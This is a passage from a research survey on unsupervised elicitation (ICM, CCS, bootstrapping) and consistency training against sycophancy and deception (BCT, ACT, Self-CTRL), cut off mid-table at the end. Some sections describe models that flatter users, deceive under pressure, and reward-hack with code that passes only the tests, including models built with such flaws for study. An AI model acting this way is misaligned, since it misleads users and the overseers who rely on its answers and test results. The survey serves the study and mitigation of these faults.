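Wen and colleagues used pretrained models that had received no finetuning. On TruthfulQA, the models judged whether answers to questions that invite misconceptions were correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they judged solutions that language models had written. On Alpaca, they judged which of two replies to a user was more helpful and harmless. Each training set had between 2,048 and 2,560 examples. The maths experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, and the others Llama-3.1-70B. Accuracy on separate test examples was as follows:

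| Task | No finetuning | Finetuned on the dataset's labels | Finetuned on ICM labels | Finetuned on GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| GSM8K | about 48% | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | about 50% | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels for TruthfulQA and maths, and beat training on human labels for Alpaca. The Alpaca training labels came from one person per example, while the test used the majority view of four people, so ICM beat fairly noisy labels. CCS did much worse, scoring at most 67% on any of the three tasks, even when Wen and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its best layer.

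They also looked for a task on which models are better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five annotators identified the man's post 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels.

To test whether finetuning is simply robust to some wrong labels, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and put them in the model's prompt as examples. These always worked less well than ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better match the model's own concept of a correct answer. That would help when the concept is nearly right, but it would also make ICM's systematic mistakes easier to learn.

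### An assistant trained without human labels

The largest experiment used preference data from the training of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 6,000 pairs of replies, trained a first reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of the dataset, which had nearly 400,000 pairs in total. They then trained the final reward model on the whole dataset. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels.

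They next used each reward model to train an assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, judged the replies. It preferred the label-free assistant's replies to the human-supervised assistant's in 60% of comparisons. The publicly released Haiku, which had far more training, won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant, so both experimental assistants were much weaker than the released model.

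A later version of the paper repeats the reward-model comparison with 5,000 preference pairs. ICM's labels did slightly better than human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The human labels helped most on two difficult parts of the test, where most of the reward models scored close to chance. Wen and colleagues explain this by saying that ICM can only bring out abilities the model already has.

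### Where Wen and colleagues expect it to fail

ICM can't find a concept unless it is salient to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and always counted that one as better. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun has no bearing on how the model ranks poems. The model was prompted only to pick the better poem, so it had no way to work out that the sun mattered. The experiment tests what happens when the intended concept isn't salient at all, but not what happens when it is salient and another concept is more salient.

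The method also works poorly on long inputs, because the prompt has to hold many labelled examples. The later version avoids this by splitting the data into parts, finetuning a model on all but one part, and having it relabel the part left out. People must still describe the task and check that the model has interpreted the description as intended.

### How much simpler methods achieve

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested most of ICM's ingredients separately in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They measured how much each method closed the gap between an untouched model and one that had correct labels. Just showing the model examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. The model can learn what the task looks like from such examples even if the labels are wrong.

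Bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the prompt for the next, closed most of the remaining gap. Combined with the logical rules, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap under prompting and 91% to 99% under finetuning. These results did not require searching for the most mutually predictable labels, although bootstrapping may increase predictability indirectly. In the discussion of the forum version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who supervised follow-up experiments reported becoming "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing".

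The TruthfulQA result has a more specific problem, which is that the consistency rule came from the correct labels. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if they were both correct or both incorrect. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the largest European city that does not host a national government. The dataset marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all as wrong, so the rule requires all four to get the same label, and a model that correctly labels one can infer the other three. This matters because TruthfulQA is the test on which ICM seemed to favor true answers over popular errors.

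With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 points on GSM8K and Alpaca. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near-chance accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. They think longer training on correct labels teaches the model something new, which a method that relies on what the model already knows cannot do.

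They also couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the published code, using settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the chosen labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Without correct labels, a developer would not know when to stop. The search also takes a lot of compute, because scoring a set of n labels takes n passes through the model, and the program rescores the set each time it considers a new label. Adding labels one by one takes at least n²/2 passes, or about 3.3 million for 2,560 examples.

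### When another feature stands out more

In all the tests so far, the datasets were roughly balanced between true and false, every question had an answer, and no other feature seemed to stand out more than the one the researchers wanted. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these favourable conditions one at a time.

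The researchers tested prompting with random examples, bootstrapping, CCS, PCA on contrast pairs, and easy-to-hard generalisation. The last of these trains on easy questions with reliable labels in the hope that the model, or a probe on it, will handle hard ones. For this, they trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They did not run ICM or any other method that finetunes the model. They used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM because it had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

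To add a competing feature to GSM8K, Canavan and colleagues paired a correct solution with an incorrect one and changed the prompt or one of the solutions at random. For most methods, the effect on accuracy depended on the feature:

| Feature added | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A remark that a professor had given one of the two answers | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation in one solution | Within 5 points |
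| One solution rewritten in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

The professor's opinion did more damage than the superficial changes, much as Alice's opinion had misled CCS. Normalising clusters of activations separately, the remedy proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, made no appreciable difference.

The results were worse for features that occur naturally. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are unrelated in this dataset. Every method mostly sorted the statements by political leaning when the prompt asked whether they were left-wing, but nearly every method still did so when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. This included the probe trained on number comparisons, so reliable labels for easy questions were not enough to make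 it use the right feature on harder ones.

A similar thing happened with online comments that could be toxic, sexually explicit, both or neither. When the prompts asked about explicitness, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Unlike in the poem experiment, the prompts named the concept the researchers wanted, and the model had some knowledge of it.

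### When nearly all the examples are true

People who look for rare failures usually have many normal examples and few bad ones. A company might have thousands of harmless programs and no examples of the attack it wants to detect. This imbalance is a particular problem for CCS and PCA because of their normalisation step. If every statement in the training set is true, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

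Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA became much less accurate, as expected from the argument. With only incorrect solutions, they were at least as accurate as on balanced data. By the same argument, they should have failed there too, so something other than the average difference between "Yes" and "No" must carry information about truth.

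They then used sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malicious file. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With at least 99% safe examples, only the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC above 0.75. That probe isn't trained on the command data, so the imbalance can't affect it. It reached 0.87 on Llama-3.1-70B but only 0.67 on Llama-3.1-8B.

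Imbalance was only part of the problem. Canavan and colleagues explain in a blog post about the study that the unsupervised methods already did poorly on balanced command data, partly because features such as answer length stood out more than safety.

### When a question has no right answer

A method for finding truth should also recognise when there is none to find. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They wanted extreme scores for the maths solutions and intermediate ones for the political claims. They measured this as the share of the variation in scores that comes from within the maths problems:

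relative confidence = ½V_maths / [½V_maths + ½V_politics + ¼(m_maths − m_politics)²]

V is the variance of the scores and m is their average. If both subjects have the same variance and average, the result is 50%. If the variance is 4 for maths and 1 for politics, with equal averages, the result is 80%. The last term lowers the result if a method gives the two subjects different average scores, because such a method may be sorting by subject.

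Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS largely separated maths from politics. Bootstrapping went further wrong and ended up classifying all the politically liberal claims as correct. These labels are coherent, and each helps to predict the others, but they reflect political agreement rather than factual truth. The mixture is artificial, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the large difference between the subjects makes some of these failures more likely.

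### Ensembles and easy questions

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. An ensemble combines 128 or 256 probes, either random or taken from successive PCA components, in the hope that some of them track truth even if the most prominent one doesn't. A version without labels adds the probes one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current ensemble on most examples. Another version uses labelled easy questions to weight the probes. Its formula gives a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

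The other remedy is to train a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus an ordinary supervised loss for the easy ones. The unlabelled data should help the probe find features that matter for the task, and the easy labels should rule out the wrong ones.

Ensembles of PCA components were the only methods that tracked factual correctness more than political leaning on LIAR, but they did not do so on the online comments. When nearly all the commands were safe, none of the combined methods or ensembles matched the simple number-comparison probe, so adding unlabelled data worsened performance there. Neither remedy fixed overconfidence on political claims.

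In a reply under Shrivastava and colleagues' post, one of the researchers warned that training on easy questions doesn't work very well when they differ enough from the hard ones. The researcher also wrote that a technique would be worth using if it solved 90% of the problem across realistic tests, including new tests by other people. No method in the study came close. Failures would also be hard to notice in practice, because the methods are most useful where nobody has the correct answers.

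### Whether coherence can favour truth over popular error

Wen and colleagues showed that a model can learn a great deal from its own labels when it readily recognises the concept. Their results provide much less evidence about cases where a popular belief conflicts with the truth, because the maths problems involve no such belief and the TruthfulQA labels benefited from the leak.

Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM. Its explicit search might find better labels than bootstrapping, and finetuning might behave differently from prompting. But it is hard to see why the search would avoid labels that track political leaning, since these are about as mutually predictable as labels can be.

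Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a more theoretical defence. They argue that coherence is not the only force at work, because the pretrained model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Conspiracy theories that conflict with most of that text should score badly. They define the coherence of a set of answers, χ, as the logarithm (base 2) of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set. Given N correctly labelled examples and a rule that trades off fit against coherence, they prove that with probability 1 − δ,

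accuracy ≥ 1 − √{[2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)] / N}, where G = −2χ* + log₂ e

and χ* is the coherence of the correct answers. If χ* is −100 and δ is 0.05, 10,000 labelled examples guarantee an accuracy of about 80%, but 400 guarantee nothing. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a pretrained model can do without the separate labelled examples because its training already contains the equivalent. They haven't proved this, and they leave open whether the available evidence is enough to single out the truth.

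The defence also fits ICM less well than their own method. In χ, the model predicts each answer only from the answers before it, while ICM predicts each from all the others. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.98 to two related claims both being true and 0.02 to both being false. Given either label, it predicts the other with certainty, so M is 0 for both "true, true" and "false, false". But χ is −0.03 for "true, true" and −5.6 for "false, false". ICM can therefore score an unlikely set of labels as highly as a likely one if the labels predict each other. Using χ instead would prevent that, though it would still favour a misconception to which the model assigns high probability.

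Qiu and colleagues' experiments give some support to coherence as a test of honesty. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to advanced maths problems, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters judged them. The small model rated the deceptive solutions as more plausible than the honest ones when it judged them individually, but as less consistent with each other when it judged groups of about five on related problems. However, these errors were deliberate, and popular misconceptions may be much more consistent with each other.

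Optimising for coherence was less stable. Llama-3.2-1B started at 24.9% accuracy on sets of 100 maths problems. Its accuracy averaged 45.9% in the best round but had fallen to 35.6% after 40 rounds.

The strongest evidence for coherent labels comes from predicting a group's shared opinions. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to infer how people of a given country or political party would answer survey questions, then put the inferred answers into a model's prompt. On questions about national opinion, Llama-3.1-70B was right 71.7% of the time with ICM's labels and 71.2% with real survey answers. Although simpler methods had matched ICM elsewhere, coherence helped here beyond its effect on accuracy, since equally accurate but less coherent labels did about eight points worse.

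The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American political independents, and accuracy for Brazil fell. With OLMo-3-7B, the weakest model, ICM's labels made results worse on three of four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues suggest asking people the questions ICM is least certain about, and found that this helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions. For factual questions, this approach would miss misconceptions that the model is confident in.

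## Training for the same answer under different framings

A model may answer a plain question correctly but change its answer when the user states a preference for another. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Developers can treat it as a consistency problem because the user's opinion doesn't affect which answer is right, so the model should answer the same way with and without it. The paraphrase loss that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT lets either answer move towards the other. For sycophancy, the developer instead fixes the answer to the plain question as the target and trains only the answer given when the user states an opinion.

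This training could succeed by making a model's answers steadier under pressure, by making them truer, or by making the model more honest in situations unlike its training. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right when asked plainly, but only 45 when the user argues for a wrong answer. Training it to keep its plain answers can raise the 45 to 70. It also makes the 30 wrong answers steadier, so a user who points out that a broken mirror doesn't bring bad luck may find it harder to change the model's answer.

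### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed the version that trains on a model's outputs. They studied the reasoning that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, writes before answering. When a question about oil spills contained no hint, the model wrote that spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When a hint in the prompt favoured the opposite answer, it wrote that oil can break down and add nutrients. For most kinds of bias they tested, the reasoning never mentioned the hint that had changed the answer.

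Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has three steps:

1. The model answers a plain question.
2. A program adds text to the question that favours one of the possible answers, chosen at random.
3. Ordinary finetuning trains the model to give its original response to the altered question.

Because the program picks the favoured answer at random, the hint is sometimes right. The model therefore learns to ignore hints, and not to do the opposite of what they suggest. If y is the response to the plain question, the loss is

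−Σ ln π(yₜ | altered question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the model's probability for each token, given the ones before it. If the plain answer is the single token "B" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3 under pressure, the loss is 1.20. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.11, whether or not B is correct. The target y comes from the model before training and stays fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by changing its plain answer to match the hint.

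Chua and colleagues trained on only one kind of bias, in which the user suggests an answer, though GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the suggestion. Half of the 20,000 training examples were the model's own responses to general instructions, which helped preserve its other abilities. They also trained a control model on its own responses to plain questions. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. For two biases, "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, they instead measured how often the answer changed.

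| Bias | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Model must explain a wrong answer already given | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| An example in the prompt has a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
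| A good bet loses, or a bad one wins | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Prompt contains an irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

On questions from datasets not used in training, BCT reduced the trained bias by 86% and the other biases by 37% on average. Without the paraphrases, it reduced the untrained biases by only 20% on average. The method did little against a detailed argument for a wrong answer, perhaps because the model copies flawed steps from the argument. It did no better than the control when the bias came from the order of the options, where the prompt contains no text to ignore.

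These results mainly show that the model's answers became more consistent. Most of the tests pushed the model toward wrong answers, so it also made fewer errors under pressure, but the results don't show that its answers became more accurate without that pressure. One result supports the case for training without human ratings. On MMLU, the share of responses with biased but coherent reasoning fell from 27.2% to 15.1%, and human raters would probably find these errors the hardest to notice.

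### Matching activations instead of answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a new version that works on activations. In one of their examples, the user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before asking what 2 + 2 is, where A is 5 and B is 4. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to process the question as if the first sentence were missing. Its loss is

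average over layers l and positions t of ‖h(l, t; altered prompt) − h₀(l, t; plain prompt)‖²

Here h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the one in the original model. If the plain prompt gives the activations (2, 1) at some position and the altered prompt gives (3, −1), the squared distance is 1² + 2² = 5. The loss covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, because training on every position was less stable. The researchers also multiplied the loss by 0.0001, since even small gradients on activations can change behaviour a lot.

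Because h₀ stays fixed, the model can't lower the loss by making all its activations alike. But even a loss of 0 would not guarantee the same answer, because the model can still attend to the user's opinion while generating its response.

To see how much a low loss could achieve, Irpan and colleagues copied the plain prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it read the altered prompt. It then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. They attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model looking back at the opinion. Copying the activations of only one layer raised the figure to 65%. (Other researchers have compared places in the network to apply such a loss; see "Updating only the final layer".)

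They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on MMLU questions with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well, though ACT tended to reduce it slightly more. BCT tended to do better on the questions without a suggestion, and it raised accuracy on them by about two standard errors in the two models with 27 billion parameters.

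ACT also raised plain accuracy in some cases, even though its loss doesn't involve answers. This is some evidence that ACT makes answers truer, but the gains were small and may have other causes. Irpan and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant text may help the model focus on what matters, or that the training may prepare it for multiple-choice questions.

The source of the target answers mattered more. Finetuning on answers from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than BCT on both sycophancy and MMLU for every model, except for a tie on sycophancy for the smallest. DPO, which also trains the model against the answer it gives under pressure, worked very well on the smallest model but was the worst method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. BCT did better than ACT against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get the model to comply. Irpan and colleagues describe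 consistency training as making existing good behaviour more robust, without teaching new good behaviour.

### An adapter for honesty under pressure

A stronger test is whether training stops a model from contradicting its own beliefs when the prompt gives it a reason to. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. For deception, they trained Gemma 2 2B and tested it on three parts of the MASK benchmark. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when asked, so it measures honesty rather than truthfulness.

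The agents' best method begins by asking the model neutral questions and recording its answers as its beliefs. It then trains the model on prompts such as these:

- The user offers a tip for hearing what they want to hear. The target is the believed answer.
- The prompt includes a false statement, such as that Australia's capital is Sydney, and asks the model to continue truthfully. The target is a short correction followed by the believed answer.
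- The prompt is the same, but the statement is true. The target is the believed answer without a correction.

The second and third kinds differ only in whether the statement is true, so the model can't do well by contradicting everything. Other examples include harmless instructions about format, which teach the model not to ignore all added text. The loss is the same kind as in BCT. Training uses roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples, applies LoRA to the model's attention layers, and takes less than 30 minutes on one GPU. The method isn't fully unsupervised, because a program takes the true and false statements from a list of 50 known facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols.

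The method closed 82% of the headroom, the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

share closed = (trained score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If training raises a score from 0.4 to 0.88, it closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% give 43%, although their ordinary average is 63%. If the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the overall result is 0.

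They tested transfer in three ways. The first was DeceptionBench, a benchmark the agents never saw, which uses different situations that reward deception. The trained model did better on it than the untrained one. The second applied the same method to a model 4.5 times as large, and it still worked. The third used an auditing tool called Petri, in which another model invents new conversations and rates the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10, where lower is better. In three-turn conversations, the average deception rating fell from 7.5 to about 5.7.

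The Petri result is the best evidence of greater honesty in new situations, because Chen and colleagues had used DeceptionBench to choose among the leading methods. But it is much less impressive than the 82%. The trained model still deceived a good deal, and a method from the middle of the agents' rankings did just as well under Petri. Another method, among the weakest of those that improved on every training benchmark, worsened the Petri rating to 8.1. The 82% is also the best of many attempts, about 150 for a typical failure, so luck probably contributed to it.

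The training lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by about 10 to 12 points. The method still passed the researchers' check for lost abilities, because the check had so few test questions that it could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points.

The best human proposal for the same problem also used consistency training. Its author cites an earlier finding by Irpan and colleagues that BCT raised Gemma 2 2B's rate of avoiding sycophancy from 48.9% to about 62%, with little change in MMLU. The human researchers submitted their ideas once, while the agents could keep revising theirs, so the agents' higher score doesn't show that they had the better initial idea.

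A separate experiment on sycophancy suggests that the form of the loss matters. Agents that could create any training data but had to use ordinary finetuning closed 4.5% of the headroom for Qwen3.5-2B. They closed 18.7% when they could also add a KL term comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% when they could use any method. The best unrestricted method first improved the copy by pushing its activations away from sycophancy. Each figure comes from a single search, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

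### When the model is already flawed

All of these methods assume that the model behaves well when nobody is pressuring it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when that isn't true. They deliberately finetuned open models to have one of four flaws:

- **Sycophancy:** the model learned from about 20 examples to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and then confirmed wrong ones too.
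- **Reward hacking:** the model learned to earn high scores without doing the task, for instance by writing code that works only on the test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on risky financial advice made the model give harmful answers on other subjects.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive when they mentioned ambiance.

Each flawed model then answered new prompts, and the researchers finetuned it on those answers. They compared five ways of producing the answers. Self-confidence generates three answers and keeps the one with the highest average token probability. Diverse decoding generates three answers by different procedures, and a small ranking model chooses one. Multi-view keeps an answer if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft, and self-rewarding adds the model's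 own rating to each answer.

The main experiment has 482 completed runs on five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Africa and Mani also tried ACT and BCT 20 times each on every flaw, and a control that finetunes the model on one answer per prompt without scoring or choosing. The table shows the average change in how often each flaw appeared, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

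| Method | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | +4.2 | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −1.7 | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 |
| Multi-view | +4.2 | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 |
| Self-refinement | +7.8 | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 |
| Self-rewarding | +6.0 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| BCT | +10.0 | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 |
| ACT | +18.8 | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 |
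| Control | −0.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 |

Every consistency method except diverse decoding increased sycophancy on average. Only 43 of 174 runs reduced it, counting all seven methods and the larger models. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually decreased, while spurious correlations showed no overall trend. Results varied a lot between runs. Diverse decoding was the best of the five answer-producing methods against reward hacking, but it still made reward hacking worse in about a fifth of runs.

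ACT and BCT produced large improvements, but some of the models may have stopped misbehaving because they had lost most of their abilities. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 28.2% and 25.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with 52% to 53% for the other five methods. Irpan and colleagues saw no such loss of ability, but they used a different BCT procedure. They trained on whole responses, whereas Africa and Mani matched the model's token probabilities wherever the two versions of the text overlapped.

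The direction of the effect also depended on model size. In 40 further runs on two 70-billion-parameter models, the five answer-producing methods always increased reward hacking, by an average of 23 points, and always reduced emergent misalignment, by an average of 22 points. Africa and Mani trained each of these models with only one random seed, so they treat the results as exploratory.

### Why a model's own answers can entrench a fault

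A model trained on its own answers also learns their faults. Africa and Mani use this to explain why BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy for Irpan and colleagues but increased it in this paper. The models Irpan and colleagues used usually gave good answers to plain prompts, while the models in this paper were already sycophantic before consistency training.

This explanation doesn't quite fit the paper's example, because the plain prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The loss of ability may be another cause, since a model that can no longer do the arithmetic can't correct a user who gets it wrong.

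Choosing among several answers can also strengthen a fault. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and these always score higher than the rest. If we generate three answers and keep the one with the highest score, we get a flattering answer unless all three are free of flattery, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Africa and Mani proved that this kind of selection cannot reduce a fault if higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to have it, and cannot increase it if they are at most as likely to have it.

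In the experiments, though, the score was usually only weakly related to the fault. How often the fault appeared differed by less than 10 points between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Generating a single answer worked about as well against reward hacking as choosing among up to 16. The control also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, which suggests that finetuning on the model's own text explains part of the improvement.

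The control did not increase sycophancy, so choosing or revising answers may have contributed to the increase seen with other methods. The evidence is fairly weak, because the control always used the model's most likely next token, while most of the other methods used random sampling. Only multi-view was significantly worse than the control in a direct comparison.

Africa and Mani think the main difference is how stable each fault is. Their sycophantic models almost always followed the same pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. As a rough measure, they compared the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model with those of a 70-billion-parameter one, and found that they differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Training for consistency preserves a fault that appears in nearly every answer, but may remove one that takes a different form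 each time. Larger models may hack more systematically, which could explain the reversal at 70 billion parameters. By the same reasoning, training for consistency would preserve a popular misconception.

Earlier training can protect a model from becoming more sycophantic. The five answer-producing methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, but left it almost unchanged in the version finetuned as an assistant. Sycophancy still increased in 18 of 20 runs when a separate reward model chose the answers, though only by 1.5 points on average. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and testing the model again afterwards.

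### Closing the gap from either side

BCT specifies that the answer given under pressure is the one to change, but when a model's stated rules don't match its behaviour, a developer has to choose which to change. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model said it would not respond to requests involving discrimination, but then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Training could make the model refuse the request or admit that it would comply.

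Self-CTRL is a reinforcement learning method that can do either. It asks the model for a rule and for a response to a related request, in separate prompts, and gives the pair a score, φ, for how well they match. The loss is

λ × (−E[φ ln π(response)]) + (1 − λ) × (−E[φ ln π(rule)])

where E is an average over sampled pairs. Here λ divides the training between the two sides. At 1, training changes only the behaviour, and at 0, it changes only the stated rules.

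The first experiment used imaginary biased coins, so the researchers could check the model's statements against the truth. They trained the model to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 coins, but told it the chance of heads for only half of them. They then used Self-CTRL on 40 of the other 50, rewarding the model when its stated probability fitted its own sequences. For example, if a sequence has 7 heads and 3 tails, a stated probability of 0.7 gives it a log-likelihood of −6.1, while 0.2 gives it −11.9.

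On the last 10 coins, which were held out from Self-CTRL training, R² (1 is a perfect match) between the stated probabilities and the model's own sequences rose from 0.24 to 0.64. R² against the true probabilities reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 from training on the right answers for the other 90 coins. In this case, greater consistency made the model's statements about new coins more accurate. This was possible because the model had already learned to imitate the real coins, so its behaviour contained accurate information that its statements lacked.

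The second experiment used rules about which requests the model would refuse. A panel of language models, each prompted with a different ethical theory, judged whether the responses followed the rules. Afterwards, Gemini read each rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse under that rule. The original model refused 36% of these requests. Changing only the rules raised this to 92%, changing only the behaviour to 62%, and changing both to 91%.

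The choice of side had the opposite effect on safety. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, training only the behaviour cut the failure rate from 15% to 0.5%. Training both sides cut it to 3.5%, and training only the rules had a smaller effect. So a model can become much more honest about what it does while its behaviour improves less. Training only the behaviour also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 10%. MMLU accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original under all three kinds of training.

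The panel also found that rules and responses agreed better in two categories of request that Pres and colleagues had left out of training. But the researchers had to prevent several degenerate solutions. For example, a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. The model also tended to settle on the rule "be safe", which fits almost any response but doesn't help predict what the model will do. The researchers therefore added a penalty for needless refusals and asked for rules that state what the model will and won't produce.

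These measures worked less well on Qwen3-8B. The model complied with so many requests that training rarely tested what it would refuse, and vague rules could score as well as precise ones. Pres and colleagues did not test whether the improved rules predict responses to adversarial requests. They expect the method to miss behaviours that seldom appear during training.

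## Updating only the final layer

A developer could limit what a consistency loss changes by freezing every weight except those in the final layer, which scores possible next tokens. Training would take little compute. It could make a model more truthful only if the activations entering that layer already separate what is true from what people commonly say, and if the loss favours the truth. We know of no published test of a consistency loss applied to the final layer alone, so the evidence is indirect.

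### What the final layer can change

The final layer has a list of weights, w, for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies these by the last activations, h, and adds up the results to get the token's score. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how this layer develops during pretraining, splits any change in a score into three parts:

change in score = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

Freezing the earlier weights makes Δh zero, so only h·Δw remains. Changing the output weights alone can be enough to correct an answer. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", an early version of the open model Pythia-1B scores "is" above "are". Combining the early version's last activations with the output weights from the end of training gives "are" the higher score.

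The final layer's only input is the last activations before it. Two statements with identical activations there get identical scores whatever the layer's weights are, so training it cannot recover information that an earlier layer computed and a later one discarded.

One of two ways to train at the final layer is to add a separate truth output, a small set of new weights that turns the activations into a probability that a statement is true. This doesn't change the model's text, so it helps only people who look at the extra output. A CCS probe is an output of this kind, trained with a consistency loss while the model's own weights stay frozen. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fitted one at every layer of their models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*.

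The other way is to retrain the weights that score tokens, which does change the text. Every prediction uses these weights, so a change that helps the model judge claims about history also alters how it scores the word "true" in a novel or a computer program. Llama-3.1-8B has about 525 million of them, while a separate truth output on the same activations needs 4,097. Some models use the same weights to turn input tokens into activations, so training them would change the earlier computation too, unless the developer first made a separate copy.

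### A toy example

Suppose the last activations contain two features. Truth, t, is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. Common belief, c, is +1 for a claim most people accept and −1 for one they reject. The model answers "true" when its score, 0.2t + 1.0c, is positive.

| Claim | t | c | Original score, 0.2t + 1.0c | New weights, 1.0t + 0.2c | If t is missing, 1.0c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
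| True and popular | +1 | +1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| True but unpopular | +1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
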